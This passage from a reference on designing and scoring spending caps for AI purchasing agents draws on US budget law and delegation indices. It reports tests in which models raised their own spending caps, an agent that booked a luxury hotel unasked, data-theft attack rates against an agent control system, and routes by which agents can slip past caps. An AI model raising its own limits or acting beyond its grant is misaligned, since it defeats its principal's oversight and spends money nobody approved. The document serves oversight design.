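The worst-case exposure is

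opening balance + size of each refill × largest number of refills.

With $50 to start, refills of $5 and at most 20 refills a month, the agent can spend $150 in the first month. Without a maximum number of refills, the principal's exposure is unlimited, however small each refill is. A principal who wants the convenience of refills should therefore set a monthly maximum on them at the point where the card is charged, so that it also covers refills to a second account.

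### Keeping the cap away from the spender

If the agent can raise its own cap, the cap shows the principal only what the agent currently plans to spend, and the most it can spend is whatever the bank account or card allows. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) reports October 2026 tests in which models sometimes raised their own spending cap when a task ran into it.

An agent may seek a higher cap without any bad intentions, because it has been told to finish the task and the cap is in the way. But the people who set the cap may have had reasons that the instructions don't mention. The laboratory's manager, for example, might be keeping $2,000 back for a repair that the agent does not know about. Someone who can see all the claims on the money should decide how to divide it.

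Muruaga's design applies this separation to every limit. Infrastructure outside the model fixes the ceilings at the start of a session, the agent cannot renegotiate them, and they can only fall as work passes to sub-agents. Muruaga also describes another control system, Progent, which handles changes to an agent's permissions much as OMB handles changes to an apportionment. Progent narrows permissions automatically but requires approval to widen them.

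The main objection is delay. Slow approvals cost the Punjab government more than they saved, and an agent that has found a good price may lose it while the manager is asleep. The agent may also know better than the manager what the job needs, but it can explain why in a request, attach the quote, and leave the decision to somebody else. The manager can also approve an extra $1,000 in advance for a stated emergency. But if the agent decides whether the emergency has happened, the manager should treat the cap as $1,000 higher from the start.

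### Money and help from outside the grant

An agency could get round its ceiling if it could pay for its work with fines, fees and gifts. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act of 1849 prevents much of this by requiring officials to deposit money they receive for the government in the Treasury. Graduate School USA's *How to Analyze Miscellaneous Receipts and Gifts in Federal Appropriations* gives penalties, civil fines and recoveries as examples, and says an agency may keep such money only if it has specific authority. The Act supports a broader rule against augmentation, which means adding to an appropriation from another source without Congress's permission. GAO also treats an unauthorised transfer as a form of augmentation.

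Congress makes exceptions for agencies that operate somewhat like businesses. An agency with a revolving fund can keep what its customers pay and spend it again. Budget Counsel's *Revolving Fund* explains that the law creating such a fund is a permanent appropriation with no fixed amount.

An agent that can sell things has a revolving fund unless its principal stops it from spending the proceeds. Suppose the laboratory's agent buys $5,000 of surplus equipment, resells it at cost, and does this ten times. Neither its balance nor its potential loss on the equipment ever exceeds $5,000, but it has made $50,000 of purchases, each with its own contract, delivery and possible dispute. The laboratory can avoid this by sending sale proceeds to its main account and letting only refunds return to the agent's budget, since a refund reverses a purchase that the budget has already counted. Federal agencies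 can generally credit refunds to the appropriation that funded the purchase.

Graduate School USA says an agency needs express authority from Congress to accept a gift that carries an expectation of future performance by the United States. A seller might offer the agent $200 of free credit if the laboratory agrees to buy only from that seller for a year. The agent's budget would show a gain of $200 and no cost.

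Somebody else may also pay for the agent's mistakes. The Judgment Fund, a permanent federal appropriation with no fixed total, pays many court judgments and settlements against the government, so those costs often do not count against the responsible agency's ceiling. Its use has become controversial. Super (2026), in *The Power of the Purse III*, says that the Treasury's general counsel resigned rather than carry out a Trump administration plan to pay compensation from the fund. Similarly, if a university's insurance pays for damage that a laboratory's agent causes, the cost will not appear in the agent's spending record. The university should charge at least part of the loss to the laboratory so that people in the laboratory have a financial reason to restrict the agent.

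In the nineteenth century, departments that had run out of money got round the limit by letting clerks work without pay, and the clerks later asked Congress for their wages. Congress could hardly refuse people who had done the work. The Antideficiency Act therefore forbids officials to accept voluntary services, except in emergencies involving human life or the protection of property. The ban does not cover people who agree in writing beforehand to work for nothing, because they cannot claim payment later. In 2007 GAO also declined to read the ban as stopping the President from giving a recess appointment to someone who by statute could not be paid.

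Agents can get a lot of free help, such as public data, free versions of software, and other people's agents. A principal has less reason than Congress to forbid it, because a free tool that does the job saves money. But someone may still have to pay for help that looks free. If the laboratory's agent uses its full budget of two million tokens and passes a job to the university library's agent, which uses ten million, the laboratory's records show two million and the university pays for twelve. Help from inside the same organisation should count against the budget of the agent that asked for it. For outside help, the laboratory can borrow the test for volunteers and let the agent accept only if the terms rule out a later charge.

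A free service can carry a large liability in its terms. In 2012 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Antideficiency Act's rule against open-ended promises covers social media accounts whose terms require the user to cover the company's legal losses. An agent that signs up for a free website may accept the same clause without triggering a payment check. The control therefore has to apply when the agent accepts terms as well as when it pays.

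### Costs that fall due later

A limit on payments favours arrangements that postpone them. Until the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 took effect for fiscal year 1992, the federal budget recorded loans mainly by the cash that moved each year. A direct loan of $100 million counted as $100 million of spending, even if borrowers would repay nearly all of it. If the government instead guaranteed a bank's loan of the same amount, the budget showed no cost until the borrower defaulted, and it showed a gain if the government charged a fee. Officials working under a spending limit therefore had a reason to prefer guarantees, even when a guarantee would cost the government as much as a direct loan.

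Under the 1990 Act, an agency generally needs an appropriation for the estimated lifetime cost before it makes the loan or the guarantee:

cost = present value of expected payments − present value of expected receipts.

Agencies count the cost of a loan guarantee at present value, which means that money due later counts for less because of interest. Suppose the government guarantees $100 million of loans and expects to pay $10 million on defaults, recover $5 million of that, and collect $2 million in fees. Ignoring interest, the cost is 10 − 5 − 2 = $3 million, and that amount counts against the limit at the start. If defaults are higher than expected, a permanent appropriation covers the difference without a new vote. The ceiling therefore limits only the cost the agency expects, and the actual cost can be much higher.

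A laboratory's agent is unlikely to guarantee loans, but it may well rent equipment. Suppose it can rent a $9,000 instrument for $150, on terms that make the laboratory pay the full $9,000 if the instrument is destroyed, and that this happens in one rental in a hundred. The expected damage is $90 per rental. A cap of $5,000 then means very different things depending on what it counts:

| What the cap counts | Amount per rental | Rentals allowed | Worst-case exposure |
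|---|---|---|---|
| Payments only | $150 | 33 | $301,950 |
| Payments and expected damage | $240 | 20 | $183,000 |
| Payments and full liability | $9,150 | 0 | $0 |

Counting the expected cost works fairly well for a government with thousands of borrowers, because most will not default at the same time, though a recession can make many do so. It works badly for the laboratory, where one flood could destroy all 20 instruments. Counting the full liability is safe but blocks a sensible $150 rental. The laboratory would do better to let the agent accept small liabilities, with a limit on their total, and have the manager decide on large ones, such as $9,000.

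Subscriptions can get around even a limit that counts obligations. Suppose the agent starts a free trial on the last day of its grant, and the trial turns into a $40 monthly subscription that the laboratory can cancel at any time. When the grant ends, the agent has paid nothing and committed the laboratory to almost nothing. But the subscription renews each month without anyone deciding to renew it, and if nobody cancels for two years after the trial, the laboratory pays $960.

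The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Leiter v. United States* (1926), where the government had signed leases for several years with money for only one. The Court held that a lease could bind the government in a later year only if Congress had provided the money and officials had taken a positive step to continue it. A principal can apply this rule to an agent by having it switch off automatic renewal when it buys a subscription. If the seller does not allow that, the agent should leave a list of live subscriptions for a person to review before the grant ends.

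### Cheap actions with large effects

Some of the most damaging things an agent can do cost almost nothing. It can email a confidential file to a stranger, delete a year of results, or cancel a standing order. Muruaga proposes that each session have six ceilings, of which only the last concerns money:

| Ceiling | An action at the laboratory that a $5,000 cap would miss |
|---|---|
| Depth of delegation | A task passes through five agents, and nobody knows who is doing it |
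| Cumulative "blast radius", or reach | The agent changes a database that the whole university uses |
| Irreversible effects | The agent deletes the only copy of some results |
| Sensitivity of data | The agent opens patients' records to check a delivery address |
| Combinations across domains | The agent reads unpublished results and then posts on a public website |
| Compute cost | None, if the cap also counts running costs |

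Even the sixth ceiling covers only the cost of computing, so a principal whose agent buys things needs a purchasing limit as well.

To limit blast radius, somebody has to put a number on it. Muruaga gives each resource a score between 0 and 1:

blast = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity.

Scope measures how many people and systems the resource affects. In Muruaga's illustration, an entry in one user's calendar scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72, an external email 0.78 and a production database 0.88. The email scores higher than the customer record mainly because nobody can take it back.

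These scores add up over a session, as payments do under a cumulative cap. Under a ceiling of 1.0, an agent could send one external email and change one calendar entry, for a total of 0.92, but could not send a second email. By default, the ceiling falls to 70 percent of its previous value each time an agent delegates. A sub-agent would start with a ceiling of 0.7, too low to send an external email, and its own sub-agent would start with 0.49, enough for one shared document.

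The scores are less exact than dollars. Organisations will disagree about them, but not about the size of a $500 payment. A thank-you note and a leaked contract both score 0.78 because both are external emails. The weighting also lets low scores on two measures hide a serious problem on the third. A completely irreversible action that scores 0.1 on the other two measures gets 0.46, barely more than a shared document. A separate ceiling on irreversible effects corrects for this.

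Muruaga's tests are more relevant to rules against harmful combinations than to the six ceilings. On one public set of test cases, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data when its list of forbidden combinations was complete, but 39.9 percent succeeded when one combination was missing. Even with the full list, 60.4 percent of 510 other attacks, in which a single permitted action did the harm, succeeded. In a separate set of tests, the controls also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve held actions and by 13.9 points when nobody could. The system keeps no state between sessions, so an agent could read a file in one session and send it in the next.

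Congress can stop low-cost actions more simply with riders, such as the one on fishing permits. Issuing a permit costs so little that a lower budget would hardly prevent it, but the rider does, because even an hour of an official's time uses appropriated money. A principal can likewise forbid an agent to delete files or write to people outside the laboratory, regardless of how much of its budget the action would use. Scores are more useful for actions that are fine once or twice but dangerous in large numbers.

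### Money that somebody needed to be spent

A ceiling does not stop a spender from spending too little. President Nixon repeatedly refused to spend money on programmes he disliked, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. The Act lets a President delay spending within a fiscal year only for the reasons the Antideficiency Act accepts for holding money in reserve, and disagreeing with the policy is not one of them. A President may also propose to cancel the funding permanently, which is called a rescission, and withhold the money while Congress considers the proposal. Unless Congress approves within 45 days of continuous session, the President must make the money available again, and the Comptroller General can sue if that does not happen.

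An ordinary delay, such as a wait for late loan applications or a change in a ship's design, does not count as withholding. Whether a delay counts depends partly on the reason for it, which is hard to prove. Lawfare's *Trump Is Usurping Congress’s Power of the Purse*, by a former senior OMB official, describes the hold on military aid to Ukraine in 2019. The official signed the first pause, on 25 July, because it lasted only until 5 August and the Defense Department had confirmed that it could still spend the money in time. OMB then transferred the power to sign to a political appointee, who extended the pause several times. From 20 August, the department would no longer give that assurance. GAO later found that OMB had withheld the money for policy reasons, which OMB denied.

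In June 2025 the Trump administration proposed $9.4 billion of rescissions, and Congress approved most of them by the deadline. In August the administration proposed another $4.9 billion, all foreign aid, with fewer than 45 days left before the money expired. A request made this late is called a pocket rescission. Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) explains that if Congress does nothing, an early request fails but a late one succeeds. The Supreme Court let the administration withhold the money but did not decide whether the practice was lawful.

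On 25 September 2026 the administration again asked Congress to cancel expiring funds, this time about $810 million of mostly domestic spending. Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* reports that only five days of the fiscal year remained and the House was not due back until November. Four days later, GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concluded that the President may not withhold money past its expiry. According to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), OMB's director called GAO "hyper partisan", and a Republican senator blocked a bill to ban such requests within 90 days of expiry. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026) reports that states had challenged the cancellation in court by 2 October.

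An agent's request for extra spending should fail unless the agent's principal approves it. If a purchase goes ahead unless the manager objects within 24 hours, a request sent on Friday evening may succeed because nobody read it.

Officials can also leave money under a ceiling unused by never asking for it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funding from the Federal Reserve up to a legal maximum, and its acting director tried to request nothing. Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) describes a 25 September ruling that this was unlawful, the third such ruling by a federal district court. In the court's view, the maximum did not make the funding optional.

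A spending cap normally leaves an agent free not to spend, which can be expensive. Suppose the laboratory's agent should renew a $300 maintenance contract for a freezer full of samples by 15 March, but decides the contract is poor value. Because it has spent nothing, it passes every payment check. The laboratory needs a separate instruction that the agent must renew, and software that warns the manager on 1 March if no payment has gone out. The agent should also have to report a decision not to buy, with its reason, early enough for the manager to overrule it. That report would help the manager tell a refusal from an ordinary delay, such as waiting for a seller to reply.

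An agent can also make the opposite mistake and buy something it was only asked to research. Newcomer's *Early Optimism Reigns on Agentic Commerce + Personal Agents* reports that the founder of a payments start-up asked an agent to help find a nice hotel in Tokyo, and it booked three nights at a luxury one without permission. A principal therefore has to say which purchases the agent must make, which it may make, and which it should only research. The required purchases also have to fit under the cap. If the price of the maintenance contract rises to $700 and the agent may not pay more than $500 at a time, it cannot follow both instructions, and the manager should hear about the conflict before 15 March.

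## Scoring a spending cap as a limit on discretion

A principal with several agents may want to know which one has the most freedom, and whether a new cap has reduced it. Political scientists have a similar problem when they study whether legislatures give the executive too much power, because they need to measure how much power each law gives. Their measures are a useful starting point for scoring an agent's grant, but the best known one gives a $5 cap and a $5 million cap the same score.

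### The Epstein and O'Halloran index

Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, use a discretion index, which is a score for how much authority a law grants, less the constraints it attaches. They scored 257 important American laws passed between 1947 and 1992, working from summaries in Congressional Quarterly, a publication that covers Congress. The calculation has three steps:

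1. Find *r*, the share of the law's major provisions that give the executive discretionary authority.
2. Find *k*, the number of kinds of constraint that appear anywhere in the law, out of a list of 14.
3. Calculate discretion as *r* − *r* × *k*/14.

A law scores 1 if every provision delegates and it has no constraints, and 0 if it delegates nothing, however many constraints it has.

To code a spending limit, a researcher checks whether the act sets a maximum that the agency can allocate to any activity or set of activities, either as an amount or through a formula. The answer is yes or no. The other 13 kinds work the same way, and most have a rough counterpart in an agent's grant:

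| Kind of constraint | Share of laws | Possible counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-making requirements | 79% | A set procedure, such as collecting three quotes |
| Reporting requirements | 55% | A weekly list of purchases |
| Spending limits | 50% | A cap |
| Time limits | 50% | An expiry date |
| Exemptions | 46% | An account the agent must leave alone |
| Limits on appointments | 32% | A list of the sub-agents it may use |
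| Consultation requirements | 29% | A duty to ask the safety officer first |
| Appeals procedures | 26% | A way for a supplier to contest a decision |
| Compensations | 16% | Extra time for a supplier that the new rules affect |
| Legislative veto | 13% | The principal's right to cancel an order afterwards |
| Legislative action required | 12% | The principal's approval beforehand |
| Public hearings | 12% | A chance for staff to object |
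| Executive action required | 11% | Another department's approval |
| Direct oversight | 7% | An outside audit |

The average law delegated authority in 28 percent of its provisions and had a little over four of the 14 kinds of constraint. Mean discretion was 18 percent. Only nine laws scored above 50 percent, while 25 scored zero, many of them on taxes, social security or the minimum wage. Epstein and O'Halloran conclude that Congress rarely delegates without constraints. They also found that discretion was about four percentage points lower when the President's party did not control both chambers.

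### The same score for $5 and $5 million

Suppose the laboratory's grant to its purchasing agent has ten provisions. Six of them let the agent decide something: which approved supplier to use, which brand to buy, how much to order, when to order it, whether to accept a substitute, and whether to return faulty goods. The other four are constraints, each of a different kind:

- The grant ends on 31 March.
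- The agent must report its purchases every week.
- It must consult the safety officer before buying a hazardous chemical.
- It must collect three quotes for any item above $200.

With *r* at 0.6 and *k* at 4, the score is

0.6 − 0.6 × 4/14 = 0.429.

The laboratory now adds a spending cap to one of the ten provisions. That makes five kinds of constraint, and the score falls to

0.6 − 0.6 × 5/14 = 0.386.

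The score does not depend on the amount of the cap. A $5 cap would stop nearly every purchase and a $5 million cap would stop none that a laboratory is likely to make, but both bring the score to 0.386. Adding a limit on each payment does not change the score either, because the grant already has a spending limit.

The layout of the grant can affect the score almost as much as the cap does. Suppose the laboratory leaves out the cap and instead adds an eleventh provision that gives its delivery address. The share of provisions that delegate falls from 6/10 to 6/11, and the score falls from 0.429 to 0.390, so the address is scored as restricting the agent nearly as much as the cap would.

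These faults matter less for Epstein and O'Halloran's purpose, which was to find patterns across hundreds of laws. Many of the errors in individual scores may cancel out across that many laws, but a principal deciding on one cap has no other scores to average with.

### The appropriation that scored 1.00

In 1961 Congress appropriated $500 million for the Inter-American Program, which paid for development projects in Latin America. The law scored 1.00 on the index, the highest possible score, as did a 1969 law on military conscription. According to the index, Congress had attached no constraints to the money.

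Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *The Constraining Power of the Purse*, checked the text of the act and found some limits. The act barred the programme from lending at interest rates that the Inter-American Development Bank considered excessive, or above the legal rate in the country where it made the loan. In its report on the bill, the Senate committee also called for a report on the loans every six months. Bolton and Thrower say the index would not count the lending condition because its categories are about procedure. The index has a category for reporting requirements, but this one was in the committee's report, not the act.

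The $500 million is arguably a spending limit too, since it is the most the programme could spend under that act. If Epstein and O'Halloran had counted it, the score would have been 1 − 1/14, or 0.93. Counting the six-monthly reports as well would have made it 0.86, still the third-highest score of the 257 laws. No single kind of constraint can lower a score by more than 1/14, so even a coder who made no mistakes would have given this law a very high score.

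Bolton and Thrower also found the opposite problem in a 1968 act on taxes and spending. The act scored zero, meaning it delegated nothing. But it capped the number of federal civilian employees and let the budget director move vacancies between agencies when he thought it necessary or appropriate, which gave him a good deal of power over how agencies work.

Both errors came partly from scoring a summary instead of the law. Scoring an agent from its product announcement carries the same risk, because the announcement may mention the spending cap but omit the automatic refill. The coder needs the mandate and the settings of every account the agent can use.

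### Counting every constraint

Researchers who study the European Union have adapted the index, using 12 kinds of constraint instead of 14. *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws* (Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of measuring the constraints. The variety measure is the number of kinds of constraint in a law divided by 12. The frequency measure is the total number of constraints divided by the number of major provisions.

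The variety and frequency measures can disagree widely. A regulation that set up an infrastructure fund put seven kinds of constraint on the European Commission but used each about once in a long text, so it scores 0.58 for variety and 0.08 for frequency. Two directives on nurses and midwives have detailed rules on schooling and training hours that all count as one kind of constraint, so they score 0.08 for variety and between 0.36 and 0.38 for frequency. Across all the laws, the correlation between the measures is 0.70 for constraints on the Commission and only 0.44 for constraints on national authorities.

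Franchino and colleagues prefer the frequency measure because a legislature that repeats a constraint presumably wants tighter control. On the laboratory's grant, the cap raises the frequency score from 4/10 to 5/10, and adding a limit on each payment raises it to 6/10. This improves on the original index, which does not count the second limit even though the two limits restrict different things.

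But the frequency measure also ignores the amounts, so it can indicate tighter control when the agent is allowed to spend more. Suppose the laboratory replaces its single cap with a cap of $1,000 a month for each of five suppliers. If a coder counts every cap, the grant has nine constraints in ten provisions and scores 0.9. Adding a sixth supplier with its own $1,000 cap raises the score to 1.0, but it also raises the most the agent can spend from $5,000 to $6,000 a month.

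Franchino and colleagues also argue that coding mistakes affect the frequency measure less. One mistaken entry changes the variety score by 1/12, or about 0.08, whereas it changes the frequency score by one divided by the number of provisions. The frequency error is therefore smaller in the 92 percent of their laws that have more than 12 provisions. But an agent's grant is usually much shorter than a European law. If it has ten provisions, one mistake changes the frequency score by 0.10, which is more than it changes the variety score.

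### Dollars per page of instructions

Bolton and Thrower measure an agency's discretion by dividing its new budget authority for the year by the number of pages about it in the appropriations committee's report. They treat more money as a sign of more discretion and more pages of instructions as a sign of less. They did this for fiscal years 1980 to 2013, counting pages to the nearest half. When different people coded the same material, their results had a correlation of 0.98, which is unsurprising for a measure based on dollars and page counts.

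A typical agency had about $134 million per page in 2009 dollars, according to the text of the 2015 draft, though a chart caption gives $144 million. Bolton and Thrower found that a chamber's committee allowed agencies roughly 16 percent less money per page when the other party held the presidency, after controlling for differences between agencies and trends over time. Epstein and O'Halloran had found the same pattern with their index, which is some evidence that both measures pick up something real.

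If the laboratory's agent has a cap of $5,000 a month and two pages of instructions, it scores $2,500 per page. With the same instructions, a $5 cap scores $2.50 and a $5 million cap scores $2.5 million, so the three caps do get different scores on this measure. An agent without a cap has no score, because the amount it can spend has no upper limit.

The page count is the weak part of the measure. If the manager adds two pages of general advice to the prompt, the score halves to $1,250, but the agent can spend as much as before. Extra text can also widen an agent's authority, as in "You may also buy from the university shop." Bolton and Thrower make this objection to earlier researchers who measured control by the length of a statute alone.

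Budget authority also omits money from outside the grant. Bolton and Thrower exclude agencies in years when user fees paid for some of their activities, because the figure would understate what those agencies could do. A principal whose agent can spend the proceeds of its own sales would likewise have to exclude that agent or add the proceeds to the total.

### Who can change the money afterwards

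A cap also depends on what happens after the principal sets it. Wehner (2006), in *Assessing the Power of the Purse*, compares the budget powers of 36 national legislatures, mostly using a 2003 survey of budget officials. The index has six parts, each scored from 0 to 10, and a high score means a strong legislature. One part covers the executive's freedom once the budget has passed, and depends on three questions:

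- Can the executive withhold money without the legislature's consent?
- Can it move money from one programme to another without consent?
- Does the budget include a central reserve for unforeseen spending?

Each "no" earns the legislature 3.3 points. The US Congress scores 6.7 on this part because the budget has a reserve. Its overall score is 88.9 out of 100, far higher than any other country's legislature.

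The laboratory can adapt the questions to its agent. The agent may leave money unspent and move money between chemicals and plastics, so the laboratory scores 0 on the first two questions. Without a cap, the agent can also increase its spending freely, so the laboratory scores 0 overall. Adding a cap that only the manager can raise brings the score to 3.3. If the agent can raise the cap too, the score returns to 0, a change that none of the other measures would show.

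Wehner's scores record formal rules, which can differ from practice. Congress earned full marks on withholding, but presidents have found ways round the rule. A study by Kevin Angell, which Grossmann introduces in *Who now directs spending*, compares what Congress appropriated with what agencies spent over several decades. It finds that presidents have long moved spending towards their own preferences, even after Congress passed laws against withholding. An agent's settings can be misleading in the same way if they let only an administrator change the cap but the agent has the administrator's password.

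Here are the four measures on the same grant, assuming that only the manager can raise the cap:

| Measure | More control means | No cap | $5 a month | $5,000 a month | $5 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and O'Halloran's index | A lower score | 0.429 | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| Constraints per provision | A higher score | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dollars per page | A lower score | No figure | $2.50 | $2,500 | $2.5 million |
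| Wehner's questions | A higher score | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

### Finding spending limits automatically

Coding laws by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Anastasopoulos and Bertelli (2019), in *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning*, trained classifiers on laws that Franchino had coded by hand, then applied them to European directives and regulations from 1958 to 2017. Each classifier estimates from the words in a provision whether one kind of constraint is present, and there is one for every kind with enough examples.

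Spending limits were hard for the machine-learning methods to find because there were few examples to learn from. Of 8,417 provisions in the hand-coded laws, only 33 limited spending by member states. The *Supplementary Materials for Understanding delegation through machine learning* give results for four methods that Anastasopoulos and Bertelli compared with their main one. Two of the four found about one in seven of the spending limits. A third found two in seven, but most of the provisions it flagged were not spending limits. The fourth found all of them by flagging practically every provision.

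The two classifiers that missed six limits out of seven still classified 99.6 percent of provisions correctly. Software that never flagged anything would do about as well, since only 0.4 percent of provisions limit spending. When limits are rare, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a tool finds them. Anyone buying a tool to check agents' mandates would learn more from the share of real limits it finds and the share of its flags that are correct.

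Anastasopoulos and Bertelli's main method detected delegation better than the other four, but it was less reliable on constraints. Franchino and colleagues judge that only five of its 16 constraint classifiers perform well, partly because there were few examples and partly because two kinds of constraint can use almost the same words.

Newer methods look more promising. Franchino and colleagues built software that uses the grammar of a sentence, such as who must inform whom, instead of only counting words. For national authorities, its counts of constraints correlated at 0.64 with hand coding, compared with 0.47 for Anastasopoulos and Bertelli's method. *Identifying delegation and constraints in legislative texts* (Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues, 2026) develops the approach further. In *Delegation Across Democracies* (2025), Anastasopoulos and Lian trained small language models on legal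 text and report high accuracy at finding the provisions that delegate authority in landmark American laws. A current general-purpose model would probably find most of the spending limits too.

The cap in an agent's grant is easy to find. A payment mandate under AP2 has a labelled budget field that ordinary software can read. The cap's effect is harder to determine because it depends on settings in other companies' systems and often on what the agent can do outside the mandate.

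### A coding sheet for an agent's cap

None of these measures captures everything a principal needs to know about a cap. The sheet below is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it. It has six entries:

| Entry | What the coder records | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case exposure | The most the agent can commit in a stated period before a person has to act | Work it out from every account, card and contract the agent can use |
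| Window | The period each limit covers, and whether it is fixed or rolling | Find out when the count returns to zero |
| Enforcement point | Whether the check comes before the commitment, after it, or only in the prompt | Try to exceed the cap in a test account |
| Aggregation rule | Which payments count together, and over what period | Split a test purchase into several payments |
| Who can raise the cap | Every person, program or agent that can do so | Look at access rights, including stored passwords |
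| Effects left uncounted | What the agent can do that costs little or nothing | List the agent's tools and what each can change |

The coder should not add up the entries. The window, enforcement point, aggregation rule and power to raise the cap all help determine the worst-case exposure, so a total would count them twice. They are on the sheet to explain the exposure and show what the principal could change.

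A total would also let a strong answer make up for one that makes the cap ineffective. Wehner tried multiplying two groups of scores, one for a legislature's formal powers and one for its capacity to use them, reasoning that a legislature needs both. This ranked the countries in almost the same order as adding the scores, so he used addition, the simpler method. Addition is riskier for an agent's cap, because a short window and a careful aggregation rule do very little to limit spending if the agent can raise the cap.

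The uncounted effects are still described in words. Muruaga's scores for an agent's reach could put a number on them, but combining that number with dollars would require someone to decide how much a deleted file is worth in dollars.

### Two agents with the same score

Suppose the laboratory's agent and another agent, which rents computing time for a climate research group, each have a grant that runs from 1 January to 31 March. Each grant has ten provisions, six of which delegate authority, and five kinds of constraint, including a cap of $5,000 a month. Both agents score 0.386 on Epstein and O'Halloran's index.

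The laboratory's agent can buy from six approved suppliers. Before each payment, the payment company checks the cap and sets the money aside. If a payment would bring the total paid to one supplier above $500 in any 30-day period, the company holds it for the manager's approval. Only the manager can raise the cap or add a supplier.

The climate group's agent has looser spending limits. The computing company refuses new jobs once recorded spending reaches $5,000 for the month, but it records each job's cost only when the job ends. The agent can run 20 jobs at once, each costing up to $400. It also has administrator access to the account, so it can change the cap. The company charges a card with a $50,000 limit, and the group's bank automatically pays off the card on the first of every month.

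| Entry | Laboratory's agent | Climate group's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case exposure, 90 days | $9,000 | $150,000 |
| Window | Calendar month for the cap, rolling 30 days for each supplier | Calendar month |
| Enforcement point | Before each payment | After each job |
| Aggregation rule | Payments to one supplier | None |
| Who can raise the cap | The manager | The agent |
| Effects left uncounted | Hazardous deliveries, disputes with suppliers | Overwritten data, results published too early |

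The laboratory's figure is $9,000, less than the $15,000 that its $5,000 monthly cap would allow over three months. Without involving the manager, the agent can spend only $500 with each of six suppliers in any 30 days, which comes to $3,000 every 30 days, or $9,000 over the 90 days. It can spend the remaining $6,000 only on purchases that the manager has approved.

The climate group's figure does not depend on the $5,000 cap, because the agent can raise it. The first real limit is the card's $50,000, which the bank restores in full every month. The agent can therefore charge $50,000 in each of January, February and March.

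The sheet also shows the group how to reduce its exposure:

| Change | Worst-case exposure, 90 days | Discretion index |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150,000 | 0.386 |
| Remove the agent's administrator access | Under $39,000 | 0.386 |
| Also set aside each job's full cost before it starts | $15,000 | 0.386 |

After the first change, the agent can still exceed the cap with jobs that are already running. It could start 20 jobs at $400 each just before recorded spending reached $5,000, bringing spending to almost $13,000 for the month and almost $39,000 for the three months. Setting aside each job's full cost before it starts prevents this. Both changes affect the account's settings and not the wording of the grant, so the discretion index stays the same.

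The group could make the first change in a few minutes, and it removes about three-quarters of the exposure. Cutting the cap from $5,000 to $3,000 instead would have achieved nothing as long as the agent could raise it again.

### Where two coders might differ

Two careful coders could fill in the sheet differently for the same agent, most likely in the exposure entry. For the laboratory, one might write $15,000, the total under the cap, and another $9,000, the most the agent can spend without the manager's approval. The correct entry is $9,000, because the entry is meant to show what the agent can do alone. The $15,000 figure is still useful as the amount the laboratory could lose if the manager approves everything.

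An automatic step should never count as a person acting, whether it is a bank transfer, a refill or an approval that goes through because nobody objected in time. A coder who recorded only the card's limit of $50,000 for the climate group would overlook the automatic payments, which need no decision by anyone.

The entry on who can raise the cap is harder to settle. Suppose the laboratory's agent drafts every request for a higher cap, and the manager has approved all 40, each within a few seconds. One coder would write "the manager", since the agent cannot raise the cap without the manager's approval. Another might write "the agent", since it raises the cap in practice. Coders can record both facts by naming whoever has the formal power and then giving the share of requests that person has refused. A manager who has refused none may have received only good requests, so the coder should read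 a few before drawing a conclusion.

Coders may also disagree about what counts as one supplier, because an online marketplace can take payment for many shops. If the payment company records only the marketplace's name, purchases from different shops count together and the manager gets many false alarms. If it records each shop separately, the agent can buy one instrument in parts from several shops without reaching $500 at any of them. In that case, having a marketplace on the approved list could raise the laboratory's exposure from $9,000 to the full $15,000. The coder therefore has to find out whether the payment record names the marketplace or the shop.

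Coders will probably disagree most about uncounted effects, because the list has no natural end. For an agent that only buys gloves, one coder may write "none" while another may think of the personal data in the delivery records. A fixed set of headings would help, and Muruaga's ceilings on delegation, reach, irreversible effects, sensitive data and harmful combinations would do as a start. Coders could write "none found" under a heading instead of leaving it out.

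A principal with many agents can measure how much scorers disagree before relying on the sheet. Two people would score the same 20 grants separately and compare their answers. For entries with a few fixed options, such as the enforcement point, they would use Cohen's kappa. Agreement may well vary from one entry to another, as it did between the two sets of labels in Khan's catalogue of overruns.

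The two coders may agree and still be wrong, because both may trust the same mistaken documentation. Wehner checked his index against behaviour and found that legislatures that amend the budget scored 44.9 on average, against 31.8 for those that generally approve it unchanged. A principal can run a more direct check by giving a test agent the same settings with play money and telling it to spend as much as it can. If the agent spends more than the figure on the sheet, the coders have missed something.
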